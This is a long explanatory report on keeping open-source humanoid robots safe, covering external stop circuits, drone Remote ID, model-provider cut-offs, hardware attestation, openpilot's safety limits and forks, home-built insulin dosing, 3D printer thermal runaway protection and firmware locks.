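The drone studies also help in deciding what the fence should do if somebody tries to drive the robot across it. In Tampa, people kept flying through zones where they could dismiss the block with a tap. If crossing the boundary could hurt someone, the robot should refuse. A teacher or nurse with a good reason to cross should have a quick way to get permission, so that nobody needs to switch off the whole fence to get through one door.

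## Watching, identifying and stopping a robot from outside

A geofence protects a school or hospital only while the robot's owner leaves it in place, and the same is true of any monitor that runs on the robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 that stops when its own laser scanner detects an obstacle, but leaves this function out of its safety argument because nobody has established how reliable it is or how independent it is of the robot's other software.

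Monitoring that runs outside the robot is harder for the owner to change. A factory can put a light beam across an entrance, police can listen for an identifying radio signal, a company can close an account on its servers, and a building can keep its doors shut to robots with unknown software. But most of these measures depend on something the robot does, such as sending a signal or responding to a stop command, which the owner can change.

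### A stop circuit around the robot

Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, built their outside controls from standard certified factory parts. The G1 moved small cubes along a conveyor in a work area of 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor closed off most of the sides, and the open side had a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through. The curtain and a stop button sent signals to a safety controller, an industrial computer that sent the robot a stop command by radio. The robot also stopped if the radio link failed, and it could not move again until somebody reset the system.

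| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes the signal on | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The slowest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the robot's own stopping time. That total determines where the curtain has to go. Under the usual factory rule, the distance between the curtain and the danger must be at least

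S = K × T + C

where K is a walking person's assumed speed (1.6 m/s), T the total stopping time, and C an allowance for a hand reaching through the beams. With T at 1.1 seconds, S is about 1.8 m before adding C, which is more than the width of the whole work area. It grows further if the robot can walk towards the curtain.

The researchers also cut the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging but far too few to show that failures are rare.

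### Why cutting the power is not a safe stop

When a factory arm loses power, it brakes or coasts to a standstill. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting the joints, so without power it falls. If a robot of height L topples like a stiff rod pivoting at its feet, its head reaches the floor at

v = √(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 0.8 m Berkeley robot, v is about 4.9 m/s. A real robot would fold at the knees and probably land more slowly, but the contact limits for a face allow only a fraction of a metre per second. A watchdog timer that shuts off the motors when messages stop arriving, which works well on a wheeled robot, would cause the same fall.

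Ding and colleagues compare their set-up with a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, in which two switches cut the power. The Siemens design has a calculated rate of dangerous failures of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one every 136 million hours. On the G1, a radio message and the robot's balance software replace those switches, and nobody has a failure rate for them. The researchers therefore do not claim that the whole system meets the highest safety rating, though its sensors and safety controller could.

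Stopping without falling is also difficult. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step, and braking too hard can knock it over. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network in simulation to predict whether a G1 could still stop safely from its current state. The robot can then stop before it reaches a state where it no longer could.

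In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping controller and tested it in simulation from 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. It stopped the simulated G1 in 96.4% of cases, with success staying above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and falling off somewhere between 2 and 3 m/s. The controller should do better in ordinary slow walking, because the recordings included much livelier movement than a robot needs for carrying boxes, but no factory would accept a stop button that failed one time in 28. When the software predicts that a stop will fail, it puts the joints into damping, in which they resist movement but no longer hold the robot up. Pressing the stop button on Rainbow Robotics' legged robot RBQ has a similar effect, and the company advises users in *Emergency stop procedures* to allow up to about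 a metre for a safety stop on flat ground.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company dealt with the problem in stages on its two-legged robot, Digit. An early version relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller. Agility then put a safety computer inside the robot and added a controlled stop, in which Digit comes to rest before the power goes off. The company still judged this insufficient to protect people nearby, so every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. Agility hopes its next model can work without them.

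A stop command works only if the robot's software responds to it, and the owner of an open robot can change that software. A builder who retrains her robot's walking controller may break the stop without noticing, while the outside button and its radio signal still work. A school that hosts the robot should therefore have a plan in case the stop fails.

The simplest way to protect people is to keep them farther away than the robot can walk and fall. If it walks at 0.5 m/s and somebody takes a second to press the stop button, it covers 0.5 m. It may then topple another 0.8 m, so a rope 1.5 m away leaves 0.2 m to spare. With nobody inside the rope, cutting the power is an acceptable way to stop the robot, since it falls on an empty floor. The school can test the power switch over a mat before visitors arrive, without understanding the robot's software.

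The standard for robots like these is unfinished. ISO lists ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, as a committee draft open for comment, and plans a second part on installing them. DIN, the German standards body, says a European version has been under way since January 2026. The committee draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. For both reasons, it doesn't cover a Berkeley robot steered by joystick in someone's living room.

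### Remote ID, a number plate for drones

Identification can help police find whoever is responsible for a robot, though it does not stop the robot. The US has tried it with drones. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit for Congress, explains the Remote ID rule, which requires a drone to broadcast an identifying number, its position, height and speed, and the time. A drone with built-in equipment also sends the operator's current position, while an add-on module sends the take-off point instead. The signal goes out by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so people nearby can pick it up on a phone.

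The FAA's Remote ID rule applies only to drones that need registration, so drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 g) flown purely for recreation are exempt. Pilots can also fly without Remote ID equipment in FAA-approved areas, but only recognised clubs and educational institutions can apply to set one up. Most people who build a larger drone at home therefore need to buy a module or join a club.

When the deadline for drone operators to comply with Remote ID passed in September 2023, police could make little use of the signal. Local forces told GAO they knew little about Remote ID. An officer who picked up a drone's ID number had to ask an FAA agent whose drone it was. There were 25 such agents for the whole country, who also helped with drug smuggling cases, and they typically answered within 48 hours. All seven police agencies that the auditors asked about this process said it would significantly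 delay their response.

The FAA has since built a lookup tool called DiSCVR, which lets authorised users retrieve a drone's registration and flight permissions. It gave GAO the documentation in January 2026, and at a conference that March it showed police how to access the data. Police therefore got a usable lookup more than two years after pilots had to start broadcasting. The Department of Homeland Security was also supposed to connect an app to the tool, with completion expected in August 2025, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

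Jonathan Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer, published a count of drones that appeared non-compliant on the Rupprecht Law website. He took four brands that sell crop-spraying drones (DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos) and found 7,459 of their aircraft in an FAA register. Compliant equipment has a serial number beginning with a code for its maker, so he checked each registered number against the codes for approved equipment. The numbers of 4,630 drones, about 62%, did not match their brand's code. Owners of such drones can comply by fitting a module and registering its number, but only 18 of the 4,630 (0.4%) had a registered module.

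Rupprecht chose the brands because he deals with them daily, so they are not a random sample. He also left out the separate online register that most hobbyists use. No drone from EA Vision could match, because the company has no approved built-in equipment. His method relies on paperwork, and some owners may have fitted a working module but put the drone's own number on the form. He has published his spreadsheet and asked readers to look for mistakes.

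These owners registered their aircraft, so few of them are likely to be hiding. Rupprecht thinks most assume that the manufacturer dealt with the rule. His figures suggest that identification works badly when it depends on the owner adding a part, as it does for anyone who builds an open robot from files.

Low compliance also makes a missing Remote ID broadcast weaker evidence of hostile intent. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID might help them separate registered drones from those flying with criminal intent. Suppose 1,000 drones fly near a stadium, and one of them is hostile and does not broadcast. Police would have to rule out about 20 harmless drones if 2% of the harmless ones don't broadcast, and about 620 if 62% don't.

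### Identifying robots on the ground

China is moving towards requiring identification for humanoid robots. A draft guideline in August 2026 called for standard definitions of unique identifiers and rules for coding them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard that would bind each humanoid to a single code that nobody can alter, as 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The plan to write the standard is open for public comment from 3 to 9 December. A manufacturer can comply by fixing a code to each robot on the production line, but someone who prints a body at home can leave the code out or print a different one.

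A broadcast makes more sense for drones than for walking robots, because a drone's pilot may be far away and out of sight, while the owner of a home-built humanoid is usually standing beside it. For a robot that visits schools, a name and phone number on its back would serve much of the same purpose without revealing to the neighbours when it is running at home.

Drone pilots already face that loss of privacy, since a stranger with a phone can learn where the pilot is standing. The FAA does not generally release names and addresses to the public. It originally proposed that drones also report over the internet, where anyone could potentially have looked them up, but it dropped the idea after running into unforeseen difficulties. A similar system for household robots would amount to a live record of what happens in people's homes.

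### When the provider can pull the plug

In January 2025 a developer known as STS 3D had a rifle on a motorised mount that aimed and fired in response to spoken commands. It interpreted the commands with OpenAI's Realtime API, a service that lets programs hold spoken conversations with the company's models. A video spread widely, and OpenAI cut off his access, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*. The company told Futurism that it had spotted the violation itself and ordered him to stop before journalists asked. Its rules prohibit using the service to develop weapons or to automate certain systems that can affect people's safety.

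The cut-off worked because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. The developer kept his mount, motors and rifle but lost the part that understood speech. He could look for a replacement, and by the summer of 2025 capable models could run on a home computer. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was running Chinese open models with up to 106 billion parameters on his own laptop. As with downloadable robot models, the model's developer cannot cut off access to a copy on the owner's disk and receives no record of what the owner asks it to do.

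A provider also sees only the requests that reach it. It may recognise a command to shoot at something, but a request to turn 10 degrees to the left looks the same whether the robot holds a rifle or a watering can. Cutting off access therefore works best against careless users and determined ones who don't hide what they are doing.

Honest builders also depend on the model provider, whose rules on systems that affect personal safety could cover many home robots. A builder who uses a hosted model should leave balance to a controller on the robot, so that the robot stays upright if the account closes or the internet fails while it is walking. That controller should make the robot stand still when instructions stop arriving.

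### Proving what software a robot runs

A hospital might admit a visiting robot only if its software matches a version that somebody has checked. The hospital can't rely on the robot's own report alone, because modified software could report anything. The solution is called remote attestation. In the terms of *RFC 9334*, an internet engineering document, the robot is the "attester" that supplies evidence, a "verifier" evaluates it, and the hospital is the "relying party" that acts on the result.

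Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, built such a check to keep cheats out of online games. It uses a TPM, a security processor found in almost every modern PC. As the computer starts and runs programs, it calculates a fingerprint of each one, a number that changes completely if the program changes at all. The TPM adds each fingerprint to a running record:

new record = SHA-256(old record, fingerprint)

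SHA-256 is a standard fingerprinting function. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so altering a single program changes the final record, and nobody can set the record back to an earlier value while the computer is running. The verifier then sends a random number, and the TPM signs it together with the record, using a key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new each time, an old answer can't be reused. The verifier then compares the record with an approved list.

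The system caught all 500 tampering attempts that its designers scripted. The first check took 15 seconds and repeat checks about 3, which is tolerable at a hospital door. In a separate test with six kinds of attack, it blocked four but missed the two that changed a running program, because it fingerprints programs only when they load.

Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation and Packet*, put a TPM chip on a TurtleBot3. The robot had to prove its identity and pass checks on its software before joining a fleet, which added 314 milliseconds to its start-up. Robots with unregistered chips could not join.

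Passing a software check gives less assurance about a robot than about a gaming PC. The log that Gedela and Yaswanth use covers programs and the code libraries they load, so someone could change a torque cap in a settings file without altering it. A TPM in the main computer would not by itself cover the firmware on the Berkeley robot's 22 motor boards. No software check can detect longer legs or a knife in the gripper, so the hospital still has to inspect the robot physically.

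### The cost to people who modify honestly

Gedela and Yaswanth acknowledge that their check rejects many harmless users. Linux enthusiasts often compile their own version of the system's core, which then no longer matches the approved record. But if the verifier accepted every custom version, a cheat could use one to falsify the log. The researchers call this conflict the greatest non-technical obstacle to such checks on open systems. Open robots have the same problem, since a builder who fixed a dangerous bug in her controller would fail a check that the faulty version passes.

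Phone owners have run into this already. GrapheneOS is a modified version of Android designed to be more secure. Its developers complain that some apps will not run on it because they use Google's checking service, which does not accept it. *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems*, a May 2026 report by Android Authority, covers their wider accusation that Google and Apple use such checks to tie people to their own products. GrapheneOS competes with both companies, so it is not a neutral source, but its proposed remedy is practical. Its *Attestation compatibility guide* shows app makers how to use Android's hardware check directly and add the keys of other operating systems to the approved list.

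A hospital could likewise accept several forks of a robot's software, if somebody reviewed them. Small projects may not find a reviewer, so the hospital could instead approve individual robots. Its staff would test the robot in an empty room, record its fingerprint, and admit it next time only if the fingerprint was the same. Unlike a firmware lock, this would leave the owner free to modify the robot, but a modified robot would need another test before the hospital admitted it again.

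The check reduces her privacy somewhat, because the verifier receives a log of the programs that have run since start-up, about 8,000 entries on a desktop that has been on for a few hours. The verifier receives this log even though Gedela and Yaswanth describe their system as privacy-preserving, on the grounds that it does not search the computer's memory. Restarting the robot and running only what the visit requires would keep most of her other activity out of the log.

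### A way in for other people

An attacker may try to use any channel that lets an outsider command a robot. Gonzales and colleagues attacked their own TurtleBot3 to see how exposed it was. By default, ROS 2, the current version of the open middleware, sends movement commands unencrypted and does not check who sent them. In one test, the team replaced the controller's commands with forged ones. In another, they cut the wireless link, and the robot then veered off its path. They detected the forgeries by adding small random delays between genuine messages. An intruder relaying the traffic disturbs the pattern of these delays.

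Their robot has wheels and cannot fall over. A two-legged robot could fall if its power were cut, so a forged command to do so would be an attack in itself. A robot that stands still when it loses its signal, as the G1 did in the Siemens tests, is much safer, but anyone who can block the radio link can then halt it.

Monitoring software can add risks of its own. Gedela and Yaswanth cite an audit in which two of four anti-cheat programs with deep access to players' computers behaved much like rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating system. Robot researchers have studied such problems less than collisions. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

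A builder who wants a remote stop can reduce the risk by making the channel accept only a signed command to stand still. Someone who steals the key can then stop the robot but not steer it. The power switch should be on a separate wired or hand-held button that an attacker on the network cannot reach.

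## Keeping limits in open projects without locks

A hospital can turn away a robot whose software it has not checked, but nobody inspects a robot at its owner's home, so a limit in open code lasts only if the owner leaves it alone. Three open projects have dealt with this problem on machines that can kill people: a driver-assistance system for cars, home-built insulin dosing systems, and 3D printer firmware. In all three, users can read and change the code that sets the limits.

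### openpilot's separate safety board

openpilot is a driver-assistance program from the company comma.ai. It runs on a $999 device that the owner mounts on the windscreen and plugs into the car's wiring. A neural network works out a path from the camera images, and the program steers, accelerates and brakes through the car's own controllers. On some models it only steers.

The company's post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* gives three rules. The driver must always pay attention, the driver must be able to take back control at once, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react. A camera facing the driver helps with the first rule. The panda, a small board between the device and the car, enforces the other two. It lets control messages through only after the driver has turned on cruise control, stops them when the driver brakes, and limits how strongly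 they can steer.

comma's *Safety* page gives the steering limit as at least 0.9 seconds of full steering to move the car one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration a is constant, then ½ × a × 0.9² = 1, so a is about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane would reach the line in about 0.85 seconds. An attentive driver may just manage to correct that, but a driver looking at a phone won't, so the limit depends on the rule about attention.

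The panda checks the messages, so the limits don't depend on the neural network. comma tells users they can experiment with the model, the interface and the tuning as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. A user who wants smoother steering therefore doesn't need to change the safety code.

The safety code is also small enough to test thoroughly. According to the documentation of *opendbc*, the comma project that contains it, the panda powers up sending nothing to the car until a program selects a safety mode. The release version leaves out the most permissive modes, so anyone who wants them has to compile the firmware. Automated tests cover each supported car and must run every line of the safety code. The project also deliberately breaks its own coding rules to confirm that its checking tools detect the violations.

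### What comma asks of forks

comma lets anyone publish a fork but sets conditions. A fork must not weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. If it changes the safety code, it has to keep the full set of tests, pass them all, add tests for whatever is new, and give up the openpilot name. comma bans forks that break these conditions from its servers, along with their users.

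Some forks enforce the rules themselves. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* prohibits reduced driver monitoring and any change that keeps the car accelerating or braking by itself after the driver presses the brake pedal. Violators lose access to sunnypilot's channels as well as comma's. A fork's developers have good reason to do this, since a ban from comma would also affect their users.

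Others accept the ban. Apilot's developers tell users that comma has listed their fork as unsafe, probably because of changes to the driver monitoring. They have also changed the panda code. In their README, they warn that comma will ban any device that uploads data, make the user responsible for accidents, and recommend the official version to anyone with doubts. People who install Apilot do so despite these warnings. The ban is also a weak penalty for anyone who doesn't use comma's servers, since openpilot lets users turn off data uploads.

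Nobody appears to have counted how many openpilot users run a fork with weakened limits, so it is hard to say how well the rules work.

### The crashes under investigation

On 21 September 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 30,000 comma devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes five collisions with stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four injured another 11. NHTSA says comma's system was on or engaged in several of them, but it has not established the cause. As 杜咏芳 (2026) points out in a Chinese trade magazine, a device can be on without openpilot driving the car.

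In one of the fatal crashes, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car parked with its warning lights on in Louisiana in February. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. comma reported that the device seemed to be running somebody else's version of the software. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying a TechCrunch report, that version was FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot.

Forks are not necessarily unsafe, and there is no public evidence that this one had weakened any limit. A fork with every limit intact could also have crashed this way, because the panda stops the car from steering or braking too hard but does nothing when the car fails to brake. comma's explanation of its safety model assumes that "doing nothing is always a safe option", since the driver is supposed to be watching.

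The limits may even make this type of crash harder to avoid. comma says openpilot restricts its own braking by design, and the cruise-control standard it follows allows about 3.5 m/s² at motorway speeds. From 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car braking at that rate needs nearly 130 m to stop, while an emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes about 56 m. The cap protects against the car braking hard in front of a lorry because of a false alarm, and leaves emergency stops to the driver. But comma also advertises "hands free driving" and software that can drive for hours without intervention, which does little to encourage drivers to stay ready for an emergency.

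### Home-built insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin. Too little leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and too much causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal. According to The Hospitalist (2022), Dana Lewis, who has the disease, and her partner wrote a program that links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and adjusts the dose automatically. They published it in 2015, and thousands of people now use similar systems.

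Their project, OpenAPS, builds in several dose limits. The software can't raise the pump's background rate above the lowest of three values: three times the highest rate in the user's normal daily schedule, four times the rate scheduled for the current time, and a maximum that the user sets. If the highest scheduled rate is 1.2 units an hour and the current one is 0.8, the first two limits are 3.6 and 3.2 units an hour, so the rate can't exceed 3.2, or the user's maximum if that is lower.

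A raised rate also expires after half an hour unless the program renews it. If the controlling computer fails just after setting 3.2 units an hour, the pump delivers 1.6 units in that half hour instead of the usual 0.4, then returns to its normal programme. Another setting caps how much extra insulin can build up in the body. It starts at zero, so a new system can cut the dose but can't add to that buildup until the user raises the cap.

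AndroidAPS, a related phone app, makes new users complete a series of learning steps before it unlocks automatic dosing. They also have to compile the app themselves, which takes some patience.

### The CREATE trial

*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports CREATE, the main randomised trial of such a system. At several centres in New Zealand, the researchers assigned 48 children and 49 adults either to an open system, which combined an Android app with a commercial pump and glucose sensor, or to a pump and sensor without the open system. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient received. The main outcome was the share of the day that a patient's blood glucose spent in the target range, 70 to 180 mg/dL.

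| Group | People | Time in range at the start | Time in range after 24 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open system | 44 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor | 53 | 57.7% | 54.5% |

The open-system group gained 10 percentage points and the other group lost 3.2. The 13.2-point difference is a little over three hours a day. AJMC, a US medical publisher, reports that neither group had any severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, and that low blood sugar overall did not increase.

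The safety result is limited evidence because 44 people over 24 weeks add up to only about 20 person-years. Even if severe events happened at a rate of 15 per 100 person-years, a group of that size would have about a 5% chance of having none in that time. The trial also did not compare the open system with a commercial automatic one. When the researchers later let the comparison group switch to the open system, that group's time in range rose too.

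Other studies followed people who had built their own systems. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) tracked 558 users of Loop, an open system for iPhones, whose time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a small, non-randomised British comparison in which 30 people on open systems spent 78.5% of their time in range, compared with 68.2% for 38 people on a commercial system.

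In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against unauthorised combinations of diabetes devices, after a report that one had given a patient too much insulin and the patient had needed medical help. According to a commentary summarised in ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023), doctors have to be willing to learn systems that the FDA has not approved. In January 2023, however, the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop that a non-profit had taken through the agency's review.

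### Volunteers who carry their own risk

People who build their own insulin systems are unusually careful patients. The Loop users that Lum and colleagues studied had an average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over the past few months, of 6.8% before they started, which already met the usual adult target of below 7%. They had also spent hours learning how the system works. Most importantly, if a user raises a dose limit too far, she or her child will be the first to suffer.

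A robot's owner doesn't have the same motive to keep a force limit that protects somebody else. If she removes the limit because the robot keeps dropping things, it may hurt a visitor or a neighbour's toddler. In the user-group formula, r is probably close to zero for insulin users and much higher for limits that protect bystanders. The insulin studies are therefore good evidence that open code can dose safely when the users' own lives depend on it, but little evidence of how a careless robot owner would behave.

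Drivers are somewhere in between. They can die in their own crashes, yet some still install a fork that comma lists as unsafe. The two people who died in Louisiana were passengers and may not have known what software was running.

### Heating protection in 3D printers

A desktop 3D printer melts plastic with a small heater, which the firmware turns on and off using readings from a temperature sensor. If the sensor falls out, it measures the air in the room, and the firmware keeps heating until something melts or burns. Early printers had no check for this. Fabbaloo's *Understanding Thermal Runaway* (2025) describes a fire that started in an Anet A8, a cheap printer notorious for the problem. The flames spread to hairspray and then to a magician's flash paper. The house burned down, and one person died of smoke inhalation.

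The fix is a few lines of firmware. With its default settings, Marlin, the most widely used open printer firmware, shuts the printer down if the temperature stays more than 4°C below its target for 40 seconds. According to its *Config Reference*, Klipper, another open firmware, checks the temperature once a second and adds up how many degrees it is below the permitted range, which starts 5°C below the target. It stops the printer when the total passes 120. With a target of 200°C, a sensor reading 190°C adds 5 a second and stops the printer after about 25 seconds. A loose sensor reading 100°C adds 95 a second and stops it in two seconds.

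Marlin has had thermal runaway protection since mid-2014. Once it is in the firmware, no command from a connected computer can turn it off. A change described in Lahteine, *Combine thermal runaway and watch-period*, reduced it to a switch in the settings file and added checks that warn builders who reuse an old file. The comments in the file recommend that people who get false alarms loosen the thresholds, which keeps the protection on. Klipper goes further and enables its check for every heater automatically.

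### When the seller removed the protection

In the printer cases, sellers were mostly responsible for the missing protection. A user on the OctoPrint forum compared a Wanhao printer's firmware with Marlin's history and concluded that the company had copied a version from February 2014, a few months before Marlin added the protection. Anycubic published source code for one of its printers with the protection switched off. TH3D Studio's *LiveStream Followup* reports that after a live-streamed review of another Anycubic model, the reviewers disconnected the bed heater and set it to 60°C. Fifteen minutes later, the printer had still not detected the fault. TH3D Studio sells printer firmware, so it had an interest in finding the problem, but it offered replacement firmware for free.

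The owners didn't know the protection was missing, so volunteers looked for ways to tell them. Since version 1.3.7, OctoPrint, an open-source program for controlling printers from a browser, has displayed a warning when it recognises firmware known to lack the protection. Users can turn the warning off, but only after reading that they are ignoring a real safety problem. If the warning were off by default, owners who had never heard of the danger wouldn't know to turn it on.

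Recognition was patchy because many sellers' versions identified themselves simply as Marlin. andrivet (2018), in *Add new capability to report if Thermal Protection is enabled*, proposed that the firmware report whether the protection is on, and Marlin adopted the idea. Marlin's lead developer worried that sellers would take a year or more to ship the new version, or would change the report to suppress the warning. OctoPrint's developer suspected that some would turn the protection off to hide the faults of poor sensors while still reporting it as on.

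OctoPrint's developer refused to add a temperature cut-off to the program. She argued that OctoPrint is too far from the sensor to react reliably, and that people would treat the cut-off as an excuse not to install safe firmware.

Some owners deliberately do without the protection. One wrote on the forum that he runs an old Marlin without "any of this nonsense" because his heaters can't get hot enough to start a fire even at full power. His position is reasonable, because firmware can't turn off a heater if the transistor that controls it fails stuck on, and a heater too weak to start a fire is safe even then. Bambu Lab's *Thermal Runaway* describes a commercial heater based on the same idea. Its resistance rises as it warms, so its temperature levels off at around 400°C. The company also adds software protection.

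Fabbaloo says that every desktop printer of this type now has thermal runaway protection, but All3DP's *Ender 3 (V2/Pro) Thermal Runaway* warns owners of that popular printer that theirs may lack it, depending on when they bought it. Still, the protection had become common enough that sellers stopped advertising it.

### Making the limit easy to keep on a robot

On Berkeley Humanoid Lite, the motor boards could enforce torque limits as the panda does. They already run separately from the walking controller, so a builder can retrain the controller without touching the torque caps. However, the builder enters each actuator's settings in a source file and could easily enter the wrong cap. The project could keep the safety settings in a separate file with low default values, and have the firmware refuse to move a motor if the file is missing.

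The project could also publish a test that asks each joint for too much torque and checks that the board refuses. A builder could hang the robot from a frame and run the test after every firmware update. Volunteers who maintain a fork could run it too, which would be far less work than reviewing all the code. On the printers, users could deal with false alarms by loosening the protection's settings instead of removing it. A robot's torque cap should likewise be adjustable within a range that the project has tested.

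openpilot's principle that doing nothing is safe does not carry over to a robot that has to balance. It suits wheeled machines better. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes an open self-driving research vehicle with a handle that cuts the power when the operator lets go. The handle is the last resort. In the layer above it, a small board cuts the power if it loses contact with the other devices, and in the top layer the main software stops for obstacles. For a two-legged robot, the boards would need to keep enough torque available for a controlled stop, so the cap can't be as low as the builder might like.

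Small robot projects also have little to withhold from people who weaken the limits. comma has servers, a trademark and a well-known product, while a university project may have only a chat group and a name. Such a project can still refuse to help with forks that fail the tests and leave them off its list of recommended versions. This gives a builder who wants help getting her robot to walk a practical reason to keep the limits.

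Warnings are harder to get right because a message on the owner's laptop reaches the person least likely to be surprised by the robot. Passengers in a car and children in a classroom don't see it. A light on the robot's chest that comes on only when the caps are active would inform people nearby, but modified firmware could keep it lit, just as a printer seller could fake the report to OctoPrint. A school should therefore keep visitors at a safe distance whatever the light shows.

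## Deciding whether to lock the firmware

openpilot, the insulin projects and the printer firmware all let the owner decide whether a limit stays. A manufacturer can take that choice away with a firmware lock. Phones, cars and tractors have such locks, and owners have fought them for years, mostly because they get in the way of repairs. Nobody seems to have studied a lock on an open robot, so the evidence has to come from repair disputes, hospital equipment, diesel trucks and wireless routers.

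### How a lock works

Most firmware locks rely on digital signatures. The manufacturer creates a matching pair of numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it stores in the device's chip. When it releases new firmware, it calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint with the private key. Before running the firmware, the chip calculates the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If the code has changed, the check fails and the chip does not run it.

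Nobody can produce a valid signature from the public key alone, so a manufacturer can publish all its source code without weakening the lock. An owner could read a robot's motor code and find a mistake in it, but still be unable to run a corrected version.

Manufacturers lock parts in a similar way, by pairing them. Each part carries an electronic serial number, and the device accepts only the numbers on its list. Adding a number takes a software tool that the manufacturer may give only to its own dealers. *Nixing the Fix* (2021), a report to Congress by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives examples. If someone fits an iPhone with a genuine screen from an identical phone, a display feature called True Tone stops working properly. Some carmakers tie a control module to one vehicle's identification number, so it won't work in any other car. The FTC accepts that this may make stolen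 parts harder to sell, but thinks carmakers could get the same benefit with less burden on independent repair shops.

A signature check can block an intruder's firmware without locking out the owner, provided she can store her own public key in the chip and sign her own firmware. In a report on the repair of medical devices, the FDA (2018) recommends that devices accept only authenticated updates, as a defence against hackers. The same defence is a good reason to sign a robot's firmware, especially if the robot takes updates over Wi-Fi, but it doesn't justify the manufacturer holding the only key.

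### What manufacturers told the FTC

The safety argument for a lock is that a careless owner who would change a number in a settings file will probably not bother to defeat a signature check, so the limit stays on.

Manufacturers made broader claims to the FTC, which held a workshop on repair in July 2019. They argued that untrained people get hurt making repairs, for example by the charge a microwave oven stores after it is unplugged. They said a badly repaired smoke detector could fail long after the repair, and a badly repaired appliance could let hackers into a home network. They also expected to be blamed, and perhaps sued, for accidents caused by other people's repairs.

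The FTC asked manufacturers for data to support their reasons for restricting repair and received very little. On injuries, they offered one case, a phone that overheated on an aircraft in Australia in 2011. A screw, probably misplaced during an unauthorised repair, had pierced its battery. The FTC pointed out that new phones catch fire too, as Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 did in 2016. Manufacturers sent no figures on lawsuits, and the FTC found no evidence that independent shops misuse customers' data more often than authorised ones. It concluded that there was "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' reasons.

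Some of the danger comes from the manufacturers' own choices. The common 18650 battery cell comes in six chemistries, all the same size, and the cells FTC staff saw did not have the chemistry on the label. A repairer who fits the wrong one can start a fire, and a better label would help prevent that.

Missing data doesn't prove that home repair is safe, though. The FTC's best argument is the comparison with cars, which owners and independent garages repair every day despite the petrol, the battery acid and the weight of the machine. That argument covers repairs that restore a machine to the condition its maker intended, such as replacing brake pads, and repair groups told the FTC that the software they want is diagnostic programs and firmware patches. Raising a robot's torque cap changes the design, so the FTC's findings are a strong objection to a lock that stops an owner from replacing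 a gearbox but have little bearing on a lock on the cap itself.

### Repair and alteration in hospitals

The FDA's report distinguishes servicing, which returns a device to its original specifications, from remanufacturing, which significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. The FDA regulates remanufacturers as manufacturers. By these definitions, printing an identical gearbox for a Berkeley robot would be servicing, and doubling the length of its legs would be remanufacturing.

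The FDA searched its public database of device problems up to June 2017 and found 4,301 reports that mentioned a repair by an independent company, including 40 deaths and 294 serious injuries. Only three of the deaths were reported in enough detail to attribute them to the servicing. Two engineers died while working on scanners, and one death followed the incorrect refitting of a rail for a patient lift. In a fourth case, a camera fell on a patient and killed them, but it was part of a remanufactured imaging system that the FDA had never cleared.

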